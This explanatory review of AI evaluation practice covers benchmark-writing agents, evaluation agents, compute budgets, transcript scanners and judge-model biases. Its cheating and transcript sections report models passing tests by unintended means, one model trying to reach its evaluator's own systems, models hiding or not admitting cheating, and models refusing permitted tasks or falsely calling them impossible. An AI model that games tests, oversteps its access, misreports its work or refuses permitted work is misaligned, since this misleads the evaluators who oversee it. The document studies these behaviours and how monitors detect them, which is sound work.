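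| Benchmark and human direction | Claude Opus 5 | Nemotron |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own choice, no direction | 98.0 | 80 |
| Rebuttal Bench, one sentence | 83.1 | 81 |
| Rebuttal Bench, detailed direction | 65.9 | 39.1 |
| Graveyard Bench, one sentence | 90.7 | 75.4 |
| Graveyard Bench, detailed direction | 84.4 | 52 |

Detailed direction produced harder benchmarks for both solvers, so the agent had not just found weak points in Meta's own models. A single sentence of direction had a less consistent effect and made no real difference to Nemotron on Rebuttal Bench.

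The comparison with no human direction is weak because it rests on one autonomous run, in which the agent also chose a different subject. The gap between 98.0 and 83.1 therefore combines the effects of human direction and subject. The comparison between one sentence of direction and detailed direction keeps the broad subject the same, but it cannot show whether the added instructions or the selected sources helped, because the detailed version included both.

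The scores are also imprecise, because each comes from ten tasks attempted once. If every task were scored as pass or fail, a score of 50 would have a standard error of about 16 points. Choosing the iteration with the lowest Muse Spark score also favours one where Muse Spark scored low by chance. The held-out solvers' scores avoid most of that bias because they were not used to choose the iteration.

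The test of human direction during a run is cleaner. In SilentTrain Bench, agents repair bugs that make a model train badly without causing an error message. After five iterations, Muse Spark still scored above 92. The researchers then split the run into two branches with the same agent, goal and sources. In one branch, a person told the agent to set jobs lasting several hours, use complete files instead of simplified excerpts, and test how the repaired program behaved. Nemotron scored 48.8 on the final benchmark from that branch and 83.8 on the one from the other. Each branch ran only once, but a 35-point gap is large even for ten tasks, and the instructions changed only how the agent was to build the test.

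### What the reviewers caught

Some of the faults that judge models found in AutoBenchmark's drafts made the tasks too easy. In one draft, the solver was meant to work out that a reply had not fully dealt with a criticism, but a supposedly neutral evidence file gave this away by noting that a table left out two models "as requested". Another draft included two well-known programming mistakes, one of which was forgetting to reset a model's gradients between training steps. Muse Spark scored 100% on both tasks, probably because its training data contained many discussions of such bugs.

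A third fault did not show in the scores. The research agent cited a chapter of a textbook on causal inference, but the file it had saved was the home page of Harvard's school of public health. Grading criteria based on that chapter therefore had no evidence behind them. Solvers could still have scored high or low, depending on how well their answers matched what the agent had assumed the chapter contained.

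The reviews affected how the search proceeded. In the run with detailed direction, the fifth draft of Rebuttal Bench had the lowest score so far, 47.4, but failed the feasibility review, so the system went back to the third draft. The eighth draft scored 43.5 and passed all five reviews. In the autonomous run, Muse Spark scored 100 on each of the first three drafts, so the scores gave no basis for choosing among them. The first draft failed all five reviews, the third failed two, and the fourth was the first to pass.

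Muse Spark both wrote the tasks and carried out these reviews. It evidently can find mistakes in its own work when it has the solvers' transcripts and a list of criteria, but it may miss a mistake if the same misunderstanding affects its review. Passing all five reviews means that Muse Spark found no serious fault in the benchmark, which is weaker evidence than approval by an independent expert.

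### Checks before anyone relies on the scores

Different checks catch different faults, so a new benchmark needs several of them.

| Check | Faults it can catch | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Run a reference solution through the grader | Impossible tasks; graders that reject a good answer | A mistake shared by the solution and the grader; shortcuts |
| Run solvers that had no part in the design | Tasks that are hard only for the models used to develop them | Tasks that are broken for every model |
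| Open each source and compare it with the answer key | Missing or invented evidence | Genuine sources that do not suit the construct |
| Have experts read a sample | Ambiguity, wrong answers, questions that miss the topic | Rare faults |

A reference solution shows that a task can be passed, but not that passing requires the intended skill. Gabor's *Every Benchmark is Broken* describes a task in Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line problems, where an agent is asked to recover lost changes to a website. The agent could pass by copying the updated files from a folder it could read. Claude had flagged this task and 14 others in an audit of the benchmark. Gabor reviewed all 15 and judged two to be false alarms, so the audit was a good guide to which tasks a person should check, but its findings still needed that check.

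Evaluators should also submit wrong answers on purpose. One defect that Luo and colleagues screen for is a grader that never checks the result, and a correct reference solution would always pass such a grader. Submitting an empty file or an answer with one mistake takes little effort and would expose the defect.

Held-out models are most useful when the designer also cannot see their past results. In *EvalBuilder*, an agent has 16 hours to build a 50-task stand-in for an existing benchmark. It can study the scores and transcripts of some models, but not those of the held-out models. This makes it harder to tune the tasks to known results, though a stand-in could still rank the held-out models correctly while testing something different from the original.

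Experts need to check more questions to rule out a lower fault rate. If they read 50 randomly chosen questions and find no faults, the fault rate could still be as high as about 6% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval is roughly 3 divided by the number checked). With 150 questions, the limit is about 2%. If a benchmark has only ten long tasks, like those from AutoBenchmark, experts may as well read them all.

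### Whether a good question writer can be identified in advance

If some models were reliably better at writing benchmarks, evaluators could use one of those and check less of its work. Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested whether some are in *BenchBench* by having models write questions in computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's beliefs. Six models wrote questions in every subject, and a panel of at least ten models answered them. Of 16,669 questions, 14,893 passed automated checks for faults such as ambiguity and wrong answers.

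The researchers measured how well each question separated strong models from weak ones by correlating success on that question with success on the rest. A value near zero means the question is a poor measure of general ability.

| Question writer | Share of questions rejected | Average separation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.5% | 0.301 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.0% | 0.205 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 7.8% | 0.213 |
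| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.9% | 0.241 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash | 12.6% | 0.209 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 14.1% | 0.189 |

Zheng and colleagues report that when writers had more questions rejected, their surviving questions separated models less well (a correlation of −0.62). They infer that many question sets look hard because they are ambiguous or invalid, which they call "difficulty-by-corruption". This is plausible, but the statistical support is thin. The six rows above give the same correlation, but it shrinks to about −0.15 without GPT-5 mini.

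They also found that skill at answering questions was only loosely related to skill at writing them (a correlation of 0.37). At most eight models did both, so the true relationship could be strong or absent. Strange Loop Canon's *Introducing BenchBench*, a separate, more informal project with the same name, suggests the same. It asked models to write solvable benchmarks that other leading models would fail. Only GPT-5.2 succeeded, with a task about calculating reimbursements from messy travel expense records. GPT-5.4 was the best at solving the other models' tasks, but its own often turned into simple checklists.

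A model that writes good test questions in one subject may not do so in another. Zheng and colleagues found that the ranking of question writers changed between subjects. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3.8 Max came first on command-line tasks and scored zero on business workflows. In *EvalResearchBench*, success on visible targets did not reliably carry over to hidden ones. An evaluator who wants a medical benchmark therefore learns little from a model's success at writing programming tasks, and still needs medical experts to check the questions it writes.

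## Running the tests and checking the records

A test with good questions can still produce a bad result if it is run badly. Someone has to write the code that delivers the tasks and scores the output, and decide which tools and how much computing power the system under test may use. They also have to repeat the runs, keep the transcripts and check them to find any runs that did not measure what they were meant to. AI systems now help with all of this, but their mistakes often produce a plausible score instead of an error message.

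### EvalAgent and the first working run

*An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, from Amazon Web Services, describes EvalAgent, an evaluation agent that tests other agents in six stages:

1. It reads the agent's source code and sample transcripts, then writes a plan with metrics and scoring rubrics.
2. It writes test cases.
3. It adds a few lines of code to the agent so that the software records each step.
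4. It runs the test cases and collects the transcripts.
5. It writes the scoring code and runs it.
6. It reports the results, the causes of failures and recommended fixes.

EvalAgent runs on Claude Code, a commercial coding assistant. The researchers added what they call evaluation skills: written procedures, reusable code and a tool that looks up current software documentation. They tested EvalAgent on AgentEvalBench, their collection of 20 agents, which includes a hotel search assistant and a medical document processor. Each agent came with one generic and one specific evaluation request, making 40 cases.

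Their main measure, Eval@1, is the share of cases in which the evaluation code runs without errors and gives meaningful results on the first attempt. Code fails if it gives every answer the same score, runs on invented data, or uses the agent's own output as the answer key. The table shows the results with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the underlying model.

| Method | Eval@1 |
|---|---|
| One prompt, no tools | 17.5% (7 of 40) |
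| Coding assistant, source code only | 60% (24) |
| Coding assistant, source code and transcripts | 35% (14) |
| Coding assistant, source code and transcripts, planning first | 30% (12) |
| EvalAgent | 65% (26) |

The often-quoted rise from 17.5% to 65% therefore compares EvalAgent with a model that had no tools and could not test its code. Ordinary coding assistants did better than that model. The 60% is too high, though, because some of those evaluations ran on dummy test code instead of the agent's real behaviour, which the definition of Eval@1 was supposed to rule out.

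Much of EvalAgent's advantage seems to come from knowing the current software, since its score fell to 20% without the documentation tool. With the tool, it still failed 14 times. Nine of those failures were caused by a missing function that one software library expects, and the researchers estimate that fixing this would raise the score to 87.5%. The methods that used transcripts received ready-made ones, so the experiment tested planning and code writing but not recording an agent's steps.

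### Metric proliferation and plan-code drift

The coding assistants tended to use too many metrics, a fault the researchers call metric proliferation. The version that began by planning averaged 12 metrics per agent. Many, such as response time and token counts, were easy to extract from a log but were weak evidence of whether the agent did its job. Each extra metric also adds code that can break. When the researchers asked for a single metric, every method they compared scored 50–60% on Eval@1. With five metrics, the plain assistants fell to 30–40%, while EvalAgent scored 65%.

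Plan-code drift is harder to notice. It happens when the plan contains a sound rubric but the code does something cruder. For an agent that gives career advice, one assistant wrote a 1,031-line plan in which an expert would rate answers from 1 to 5, but its code checked for certain keywords instead. For a trip planner, the same method counted matches with 30 action verbs, so a sentence saying a museum was closed scored as well as a detailed plan for visiting it. This assistant used keyword matching for 15 of the 20 agents, and EvalAgent did so for four.

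Someone who approves the plan and later sees a plausible score has no reason to suspect any of this. Comparing the scoring code with the plan would reveal it, as would giving the scorer a useless answer that contains the right words.

### An AI that judges evaluations

There is no correct answer to check an evaluation against, so the researchers had another agent compare evaluations in pairs. This meta-evaluator, based on Claude Opus 4.5, opened the files, read the plans and code, and picked a winner overall and on each of five criteria. Three human experts judged the same 40 pairs, each containing one evaluation by EvalAgent and one by the assistant that planned first. The meta-evaluator agreed with the human majority on the overall winner in 39 of the 40 pairs, and on the individual criteria in 150 of 200 judgments (75%).

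Both figures are less impressive than they look, because EvalAgent usually won. The experts preferred it in 79.5% of comparisons. That percentage probably refers to the 200 detailed judgments, since it is impossible with 40 overall verdicts. If so, always choosing EvalAgent would have matched the experts on more of the detailed judgments than the meta-evaluator did. The researchers also report a chance-corrected agreement of 0.687, but the statistic they used (Gwet's AC1) stays high when one answer dominates.

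Agreement was lowest on the quality of the plan (50%) and on whether the code followed it (60%). The second criterion should catch plan-code drift, so it is a poor check to leave entirely to an AI evaluator.

### Computing budgets and unfinished runs

Elicitation means the prompts, tools and computing budget that evaluators use to bring out what a system can do. The budget is usually a limit on tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. A low limit makes models look less capable, especially on long tasks, where they run out of tokens first.

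The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured this effect on its cybersecurity tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, which here means the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The leading models had a time horizon of about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with a limit of 50 million. Models solved around 8% of the tasks only when they had 10 million tokens or more. For models released over the past year, the trend in time horizon was also about 60% steeper at the higher limit, which made the field appear to be moving faster.

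McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with five runs per task. They allowed 5 million tokens per question on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with about 64,000 in typical published tests. Scores on that benchmark and on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, kept improving well beyond the usual token budgets. Scores on HealthBench, which consists of medical conversations, levelled off within the usual budget.

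How a model may use its budget also matters. In one of McFadyen and colleagues' conditions, the software reported whether each answer was correct and let the model submit up to 999 times. This is fairly realistic for hacking, since a hacker can usually see whether an attack worked, but unrealistic for medical questions, where nobody is there to confirm the right answer. The researchers also ran a condition without feedback, and a report that gives only one of the two scores should state which.

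A score can also stop rising because of the test software. McFadyen and colleagues warn that limits on time or turns can create a false plateau, so the software should record why each run ended. A run that runs out of tokens scores zero, as does one that gives a wrong answer, but only the wrong answer is good evidence that the model could not do the task.

### Repeating the runs

Agents often succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Researchers at Princeton University argue in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) that repeated runs should be a basic requirement, and they run each task five times.

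Suppose two agents each average 70% on 100 tasks. The first solves the same 70 tasks in every run, while the second has a 70% chance on every task in each run. Over five runs, the second solves nearly all 100 at least once (1 − 0.3⁵ = 99.8%) but only about 17 every time (0.7⁵ = 16.8%). A single run cannot distinguish the two agents. Someone worried about misuse should care most about what an agent can do at least once, and a company that wants to leave it unsupervised should care about what it does every time.

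Repeating tests is expensive, so AISI has released optstop, a tool that keeps running tests where the results are uncertain and stops where they are precise enough.

### What 6,390 transcripts revealed

Repeating a faulty test only makes the wrong answer more precise. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* and a longer technical account describe what the institute found in 6,390 transcripts of its own cyber tests. Nine models had each tried 71 tasks ten times, and each task was to find a hidden string of text called a flag.

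Staff first read a sample of failed attempts, then used counts and searches to see how common the problems were. About 30% of one model's transcripts were roughly 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in those transcripts were versions of an apology and refusal. It typically entered these into the tool for submitting flags, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The pass rate had counted every refusal as a failure, and AISI concluded that it could not say whether the model could solve tasks it had never tried.

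Three other models gave up more gradually. In failed attempts, 20–60% of their messages were statements that the task was impossible, requests for more information or instructions to the user.

AISI's methods sometimes gave conflicting results. A keyword search found a refusal in 10% of the transcripts from one developer's newest model, and a usage-policy warning in 31%. A language model that scanned a small subset of the transcripts flagged almost nothing for the same model. The scan covered commentary but not tool calls, and more than three-quarters of the tested model's commentary messages were empty. That may explain the difference, although the subset could also have missed the affected tasks. AISI had not checked the scan against human labels.

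### How a scanner is written and tested

Evaluators use the word "scanner" for any automated method of finding a pattern in transcripts. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) explains how to build one with Inspect Scout, a free software library. Staff from AISI, CAISI (the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation) and METR, an independent evaluator, helped write the paper.

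The researchers' example is a scanner that detects refusals. They first read low-scoring transcripts from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, and noticed that some agents had declined to take key steps. Searching for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" missed refusals that were worded differently, so they asked a language model to sort each transcript into one of four categories, from no refusal to a persistent refusal in which the agent never attempts the task. In early trials on a few transcripts, the scanner sometimes continued the agent's task instead of grading the transcript, so they made its instructions clearer.

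Next, a researcher labelled a set of transcripts by hand. On 400 samples, the scanner's F1 score for detecting a refusal was 0.998, and it chose the right category 99% of the time. Reading the results also showed that the definitions didn't cover some models' habit of abandoning a task by claiming that it was unsolvable or that the software was broken. The researchers added this behaviour to the rubric and checked the revised scanner against the labelled set again.

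That last comparison is weaker than the first, because a rubric revised to fit a set of examples will tend to do well on them, so a final test needs fresh transcripts. Refusals are also fairly easy to recognise. For subjective qualities such as harmfulness, Dubois and colleagues advise having several people label the transcripts before seeing the scanner's output.

In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) tried harder cases. Their scanners looked for four faults in the tests themselves: answers the agent could find, broken tools, tasks the agent could pass by guessing, and unclear answer formats. The scanners found real faults in five widely used benchmarks, including some that human reviewers struggled to identify unaided. But they also missed faults, and their performance varied greatly between benchmarks,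 types of fault and models. The measured accuracy could be too high, because the reviewers could see the scanners' output when they graded the 742 test transcripts and it may have influenced their labels.

### Runs too long to read

Some agents now produce more text in one run than a person could read in months. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that turns such a run into a timeline. The tool puts every output in order, extracts recorded events such as messages from the operator, and has judge models label what the agent was doing. Each label links to the part of the transcript that supports it, so a reviewer can check the label.

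The researchers tried it on an agent that had to carry out a machine learning study and write the paper. The run generated almost 13 million tokens, 89% of them from sub-agents to which the main agent had delegated work. The timeline showed a lot of routine operations and manuscript writing, but little sign of sustained work on forming hypotheses. A grader who saw only the finished paper could easily have missed that.

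Transect labels a sub-agent by what the main agent asked it to do, which may differ from what it did. Because so much of the work is delegated, a reviewer should open some of the sub-agents' records. The tool can also have several judge models vote on a label, but Pilditch and colleagues stress that the label can be wrong even when the judge models agree, and they leave the reviewer responsible for deciding what the evidence supports.

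### Cheating by the system under test

A model can also pass a test without doing the intended task. CAISI used language models to search its old transcripts for such cases, as described in *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025). It gave each of three reviewer models a rubric of known tricks, the transcript, the original score and information about the intended solution. The models rated their confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI counted detections with an average rating of at least 5. Staff then checked each case of successful cheating.

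| Benchmark | Unintended solution | Cases found |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (40 tasks) | Finding the flag or a walkthrough online | GPT-5: 3; o3: 1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (498 tasks) | Looking up a later version of the code | o3: 2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Passing the tests without properly fixing the fault | o4-mini: 5 |
| CVE-Bench (15 tasks, internal version) | Causing the required damage without using the specified weakness | At least five models |

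In one CVE-Bench task, GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a flaw that would trap a server in an endless loop. It flooded the server with random data instead, and the grader passed it because the server had stopped responding.

Successful cheating on five of 498 tasks changes a score by one percentage point. On a 15-task benchmark, a loophole in one task can change the score by almost seven points, and CAISI found that several models exploited the same loopholes. Failed attempts to cheat were much more common. In one analysis, all 14 models tried to guess flags on Cybench, and none succeeded.

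Calling this cheating can be unfair to the model. CAISI, for example, had not told models not to look up Cybench solutions. NIST (2025), CAISI's parent agency, points out that the important question for a measurement is whether the solution violated the evaluator's intent. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes the changes it made: clearer rules, no internet access in coding tests, and restricted access in cyber tests. It also recommends starting with "overzealous" reviewer models, because people can discard false alarms but won't see cases the reviewer missed.

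In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model in its analysis had tried to cheat in some cyber tests. According to The Decoder, the rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475). More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less often. One model faced a task that was impossible because of a configuration error, and ran code on an outside service in an attempt to reach AISI's own systems. (A week after publishing these results, AISI discovered a more serious incident in another cyber test.)

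Asking the models was little help, because they did not reliably admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention it, and in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. AISI therefore relied on an AI monitor, which it revised several times to reduce false alarms. AISI estimated how many cases the monitor missed from examples that people had found. That estimate cannot cover tricks that nobody has noticed, and AISI describes its rates as lower bounds. It also reviews transcripts manually before publishing any capability result.

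### Scoring a run that involved cheating

Evaluators who find cheating must still decide how to score it, and that decision can matter more than anything else in the evaluation. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and estimated its 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
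| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Counting the attempts as failures assumes that the model could not have solved those tasks honestly, which nobody knows. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it did not do. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

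METR considered none of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. A better solution would be to close the loophole and rerun the task, if there is time before the decision that depends on the result.

### Which transcripts people should still read

Human assessors need to read some records chosen at random and some that a scanner has flagged. Random reading alone is a poor way to find rare problems, and reading only flagged records will never reveal what the scanner misses.

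Assessors should read every flagged run that could change a reported score. Dubois and colleagues also suggest looking at runs that hit a limit, successes that took suspiciously few steps, and cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easier ones. For a specific incident, the five turns before and after it can be more useful than the whole transcript.

The random sample has to be large enough to allow for faults that the reader misses. Mohl and colleagues calculate that ruling out a fault rate of 5% or more takes about 75 transcripts if people grade them, or 120 if a scanner does, provided that no faults turn up. They assume that people notice 80% of faults and scanners 50%. If 5% of transcripts are faulty, a person therefore has a 4% chance of finding a fault in any given transcript. The chance of finding none in 75 is 0.96⁷⁵, or just under 5%. For a scanner, the chance of finding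 none in 120 is 0.975¹²⁰, which is also just under 5%. Because the 50% is an assumption, anyone relying on a scanner has to check some unflagged transcripts to find out its real detection rate.

These numbers apply to one model on one benchmark. A sample of 75 transcripts for each of AISI's nine models would total 675, about a tenth of all the transcripts. Many of those transcripts were longer than 10,000 words, which takes about 40 minutes to read, so one person could need more than ten weeks to read the sample.

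The calculation also treats transcripts as independent, but ten attempts at the same broken task will all contain the same fault. The sample should therefore cover as many tasks as possible. AISI had 71 tasks, so a sample of 75 transcripts can include at least one attempt at each.

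## Grading open-ended answers with a language model

Judge models now do much of the grading of open-ended answers, such as summaries, legal letters or medical advice. They handle clear cases well, but irrelevant factors, such as which answer comes first, can change their verdicts.

### What a judge model receives

Most judge models are ordinary language models with a grading prompt. The prompt contains the question, the answer, the criteria and the required format for the verdict, which the evaluation software extracts and adds to the results. There are four common methods:

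- Single score: the judge sees one answer and gives it a number, such as 7 out of 10.
- Pairwise choice: the judge sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie.
- Reference answer: the prompt includes a model answer for comparison.
- Yes-or-no rubric: the judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion on a list, and software adds up the points.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes how a language model can choose the better of two answers, score a single answer, or grade an answer against a reference solution. It notes that single scores may miss small differences between answers and may shift when the judge model changes. Pairwise choice handles small differences better, but the number of pairs grows quickly, from 45 per question for 10 models to 1,225 for 50.

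Some judges can also use tools, as the meta-evaluator in the EvalAgent study did. Tools help most when a verdict depends on something the judge can look up or run, and much less when it depends on a quality such as whether a letter is tactful. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked 12 judges whether programs would pass particular tests. The judges' accuracy ranged from 46% to 97%, but a judge that could run the programs could check the results directly.

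### How a vague criterion changes the grade

Suppose a shop gives refunds for 30 days and exchanges for 60. A customer asks about returning a jacket after 40 days, and an AI assistant replies, "Sorry, it's too late for a refund, but you can still exchange it." The rubric gives one point for each criterion, and the reply needs all three to pass:

1. It says that a refund is no longer possible.
2. It says that an exchange is still possible.
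3. It is helpful.

The reply clearly earns the first two points. Whether it earns the third depends on what the judge takes "helpful" to mean. One judge might give the point because the reply offers an alternative, while another might refuse because the reply doesn't mention the deadline for an exchange. If the evaluator changes the third criterion to "It gives the last day for an exchange", any careful judge will fail the reply.

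A criterion that combines two requirements causes a similar problem, because a judge may give the point when the answer meets only one. In their prompt, Pombal and colleagues instructed the judge to pass an answer only if it met every part of a criterion.

### The 80% figure from 2023

Zheng and colleagues provided the first strong evidence for using language models as judges. They had GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare six models' answers to 80 conversational questions. GPT-4 agreed with the people 85% of the time, slightly more often than the people agreed with one another (81%).

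Both figures leave out ties, including cases where GPT-4's verdict changed when the researchers swapped the order of the answers. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with people on 66% of votes, still about as often as people agreed with one another (63%), but neither rate was high. Even without ties, agreement was only about 70% when the two models being compared were similar in quality, compared with nearly 100% when they were far apart.

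The result was also about which answers people preferred, and a judge can match those preferences without noticing errors. When the same researchers had GPT-4 grade pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, showing each pair in both orders, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. GPT-4 could solve some of the problems it misgraded when asked directly.

### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

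*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports the largest test of judge models so far, with about 541,000 judgments from 21 models made by nine developers. The test used three benchmarks: MT-Bench, with 2,391 comparisons that record human preferences; JudgeBench, with 350 items where one answer is objectively correct; and RewardBench, with 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer.

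The table shows six of the judges. Kappa is agreement corrected for chance. Position bias is the distance between 0.5 and the share of verdicts favoring the first answer, when the judge graded every pair in both orders.

| Judge | MT-Bench agreement | MT-Bench kappa | JudgeBench kappa | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.004 |
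| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.465 | 0.283 | 0.057 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 0.457 | 0.606 | 0.083 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.5% | 0.437 | 0.578 | 0.125 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 0.406 | 0.289 | 0.192 |

On MT-Bench, kappa was 33.8 to 41.3 points lower than raw agreement for every judge. Chance agreement, the reason Norman and colleagues give, cannot explain the whole gap. If the three possible verdicts are equally common, two graders agree by chance a third of the time, and one judge's raw agreement of 84.9% would give a kappa of 0.77. Its reported kappa was 0.511, which would correspond to agreement of only 67%. The rest of the gap probably arises because the raw figure leaves out items that people called ties, while kappa seems to include them.

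Ties are a known weakness of judge models. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 declared a tie on only 4.25% of single-question conversations. An agreement of 67% would be almost the same as GPT-4's 66% in 2023, but judges may still have improved. People agree with one another only about 63% of the time on MT-Bench, which leaves little room for a better judge to stand out.

The judges' kappas varied much more on JudgeBench, from 0.271 to 0.875, than on MT-Bench, where they ranged from 0.376 to 0.511. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench, close behind the leaders, but 20th on JudgeBench. (The paper's summary gives the largest change in rank as 14 places, but its detailed results show 15.) Anyone who chose Llama to check facts or code because of its MT-Bench result would have picked one of the worst judges for the job.

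The study switched off step-by-step reasoning in the seven models that have it built in, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those models might do better with reasoning on, especially on JudgeBench. The study also used only one pairwise prompt.

### How a judge can be repeatable and biased

Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash each repeated their own verdicts almost every time, with repeatability scores of 0.992 and 0.988 out of 1, but they also had the two largest position biases.

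A judge can be perfectly repeatable and still favor whichever answer comes first. Suppose it sees ten pairs of answers, each in both orders, for 20 verdicts in total. For six pairs it picks the same answer in both orders, which gives six verdicts to each position. For the other four pairs it picks whichever answer comes first, which adds eight verdicts for the first position. The first answer therefore wins 14 of 20 times, or 70%, and the position bias is 0.20. If the judge gives the same 20 verdicts the next day, its repeatability is perfect, even though the winner of four of the ten pairs still depends only on the order.

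### Asking the same judge again

Other judges give different verdicts when the same input is repeated. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare each of 29 pairs of good answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a question differed from its most common verdict. Each judge gave the same verdict every time on eight to ten questions, but on eight others more than 20% of its verdicts differed from the most common one. On one reasoning question 56% did, which is possible because there were three options.

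Part of this variation probably comes from position bias, because Yagubyan shuffled the order of the answers between trials. Setting the temperature (which controls how random a model's output is) to zero reduced the average from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Rewording the prompt while keeping its meaning changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. The two judges also disagreed on 7 of the 29 questions.

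A majority vote over 11 trials matched the 50-trial majority 95% of the time, compared with 86.6% for a single trial. But voting does not remove bias, because Qwen 3 8B would mostly give the same verdict all 11 times if the order stayed the same.

A language model judge can change some of its verdicts between runs and still pick the same overall winner. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) describes a trial in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, at temperature zero, judged the same 50 pairs ten times. The average rate of changed verdicts was 6.4%, and verdicts varied on ten of the pairs, but the same model won overall every time. One run may therefore be enough to find a clear winner, but not to choose between closely matched models or decide whether a particular answer passes.

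Yagubyan also had the judges score each answer separately from 1 to 10. The average gap between the two answers was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, while repeated scores for the same answer typically varied by about 0.6. The judges often picked a winner even though their own scores gave little reason to prefer either answer.

### The choice of scale

The range of a grading scale can change how closely a language model's scores agree with people's. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six language models score 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. They measured agreement between the average human and average model scores with an intraclass correlation, which reaches 1 only if the scores are identical.

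| Scale | All 150 items | MT-Bench items only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 0.517 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 0.570 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 0.470 |

The 0–5 scale was best overall and the 0–10 scale worst, although the 0–10 scale was best on MT-Bench. Each benchmark contributed only 25 items, so these differences are weak evidence for preferring one scale everywhere. The type of task mattered much more. On the 0–5 scale, agreement was 0.905 for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing and 0.582 for judging summaries.

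Scores from different scales may not be comparable even after conversion to a common range. When the researchers converted Mistral 7B's scores for MT-Bench answers, its agreement with itself across the three scales was only 0.479. The results don't show whether fewer options are better, because graders could use fractions on every scale.

### Position bias

Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested language models as judges on pairs of very similar answers. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65% of the pairs, and Claude-v1 did so for 24%.

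Norman and colleagues provide better evidence of progress on position bias than Soumik (2026) does in *Judging the Judges*. When Norman and colleagues swapped the order of the answers, the median judge changed its verdict on 9% of MT-Bench items and 17% of the harder JudgeBench items. Soumik concludes that position bias is now negligible because five judges showed a bias of at most 0.04 when both answers were identical. That test is too easy, since the judges in the 2023 study also declared a tie whenever the answers were identical.

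Position bias is still large when the answers are close or the judge cannot declare a tie. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports that judges forced to choose between two summaries picked the same position in both orders for 24% of pairs with GPT-OSS-120b and up to 53% with DeepSeek-V3.1.

A judge's bias can also vary between tasks, so a low figure on one benchmark does not guarantee a low figure on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a modest position bias of 0.041 in Norman and colleagues' test on MT-Bench. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries, the order affected its verdict on 908 pairs. It chose the answer shown second both times for 794 of these pairs and the answer shown first both times for only one.

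### Verbosity and formatting bias

Verbosity bias is a preference for longer answers even when the extra length adds nothing. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers with reworded copies of their own lists. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, compared with 8.7% for GPT-4.

Norman and colleagues found almost no link between length and verdict on MT-Bench, with correlations below 0.011 for all 21 judges. However, ordinary answers that differ in length can also differ in quality. Soumik tested length more directly by comparing answers with longer versions that added no new facts. Soumik also compared plain prose with the same content formatted with headings and lists. The table shows the share of verdicts favoring the longer or formatted version minus the share favoring the other version, so an unbiased judge would score zero.

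| Judge | Longer version | Formatted version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
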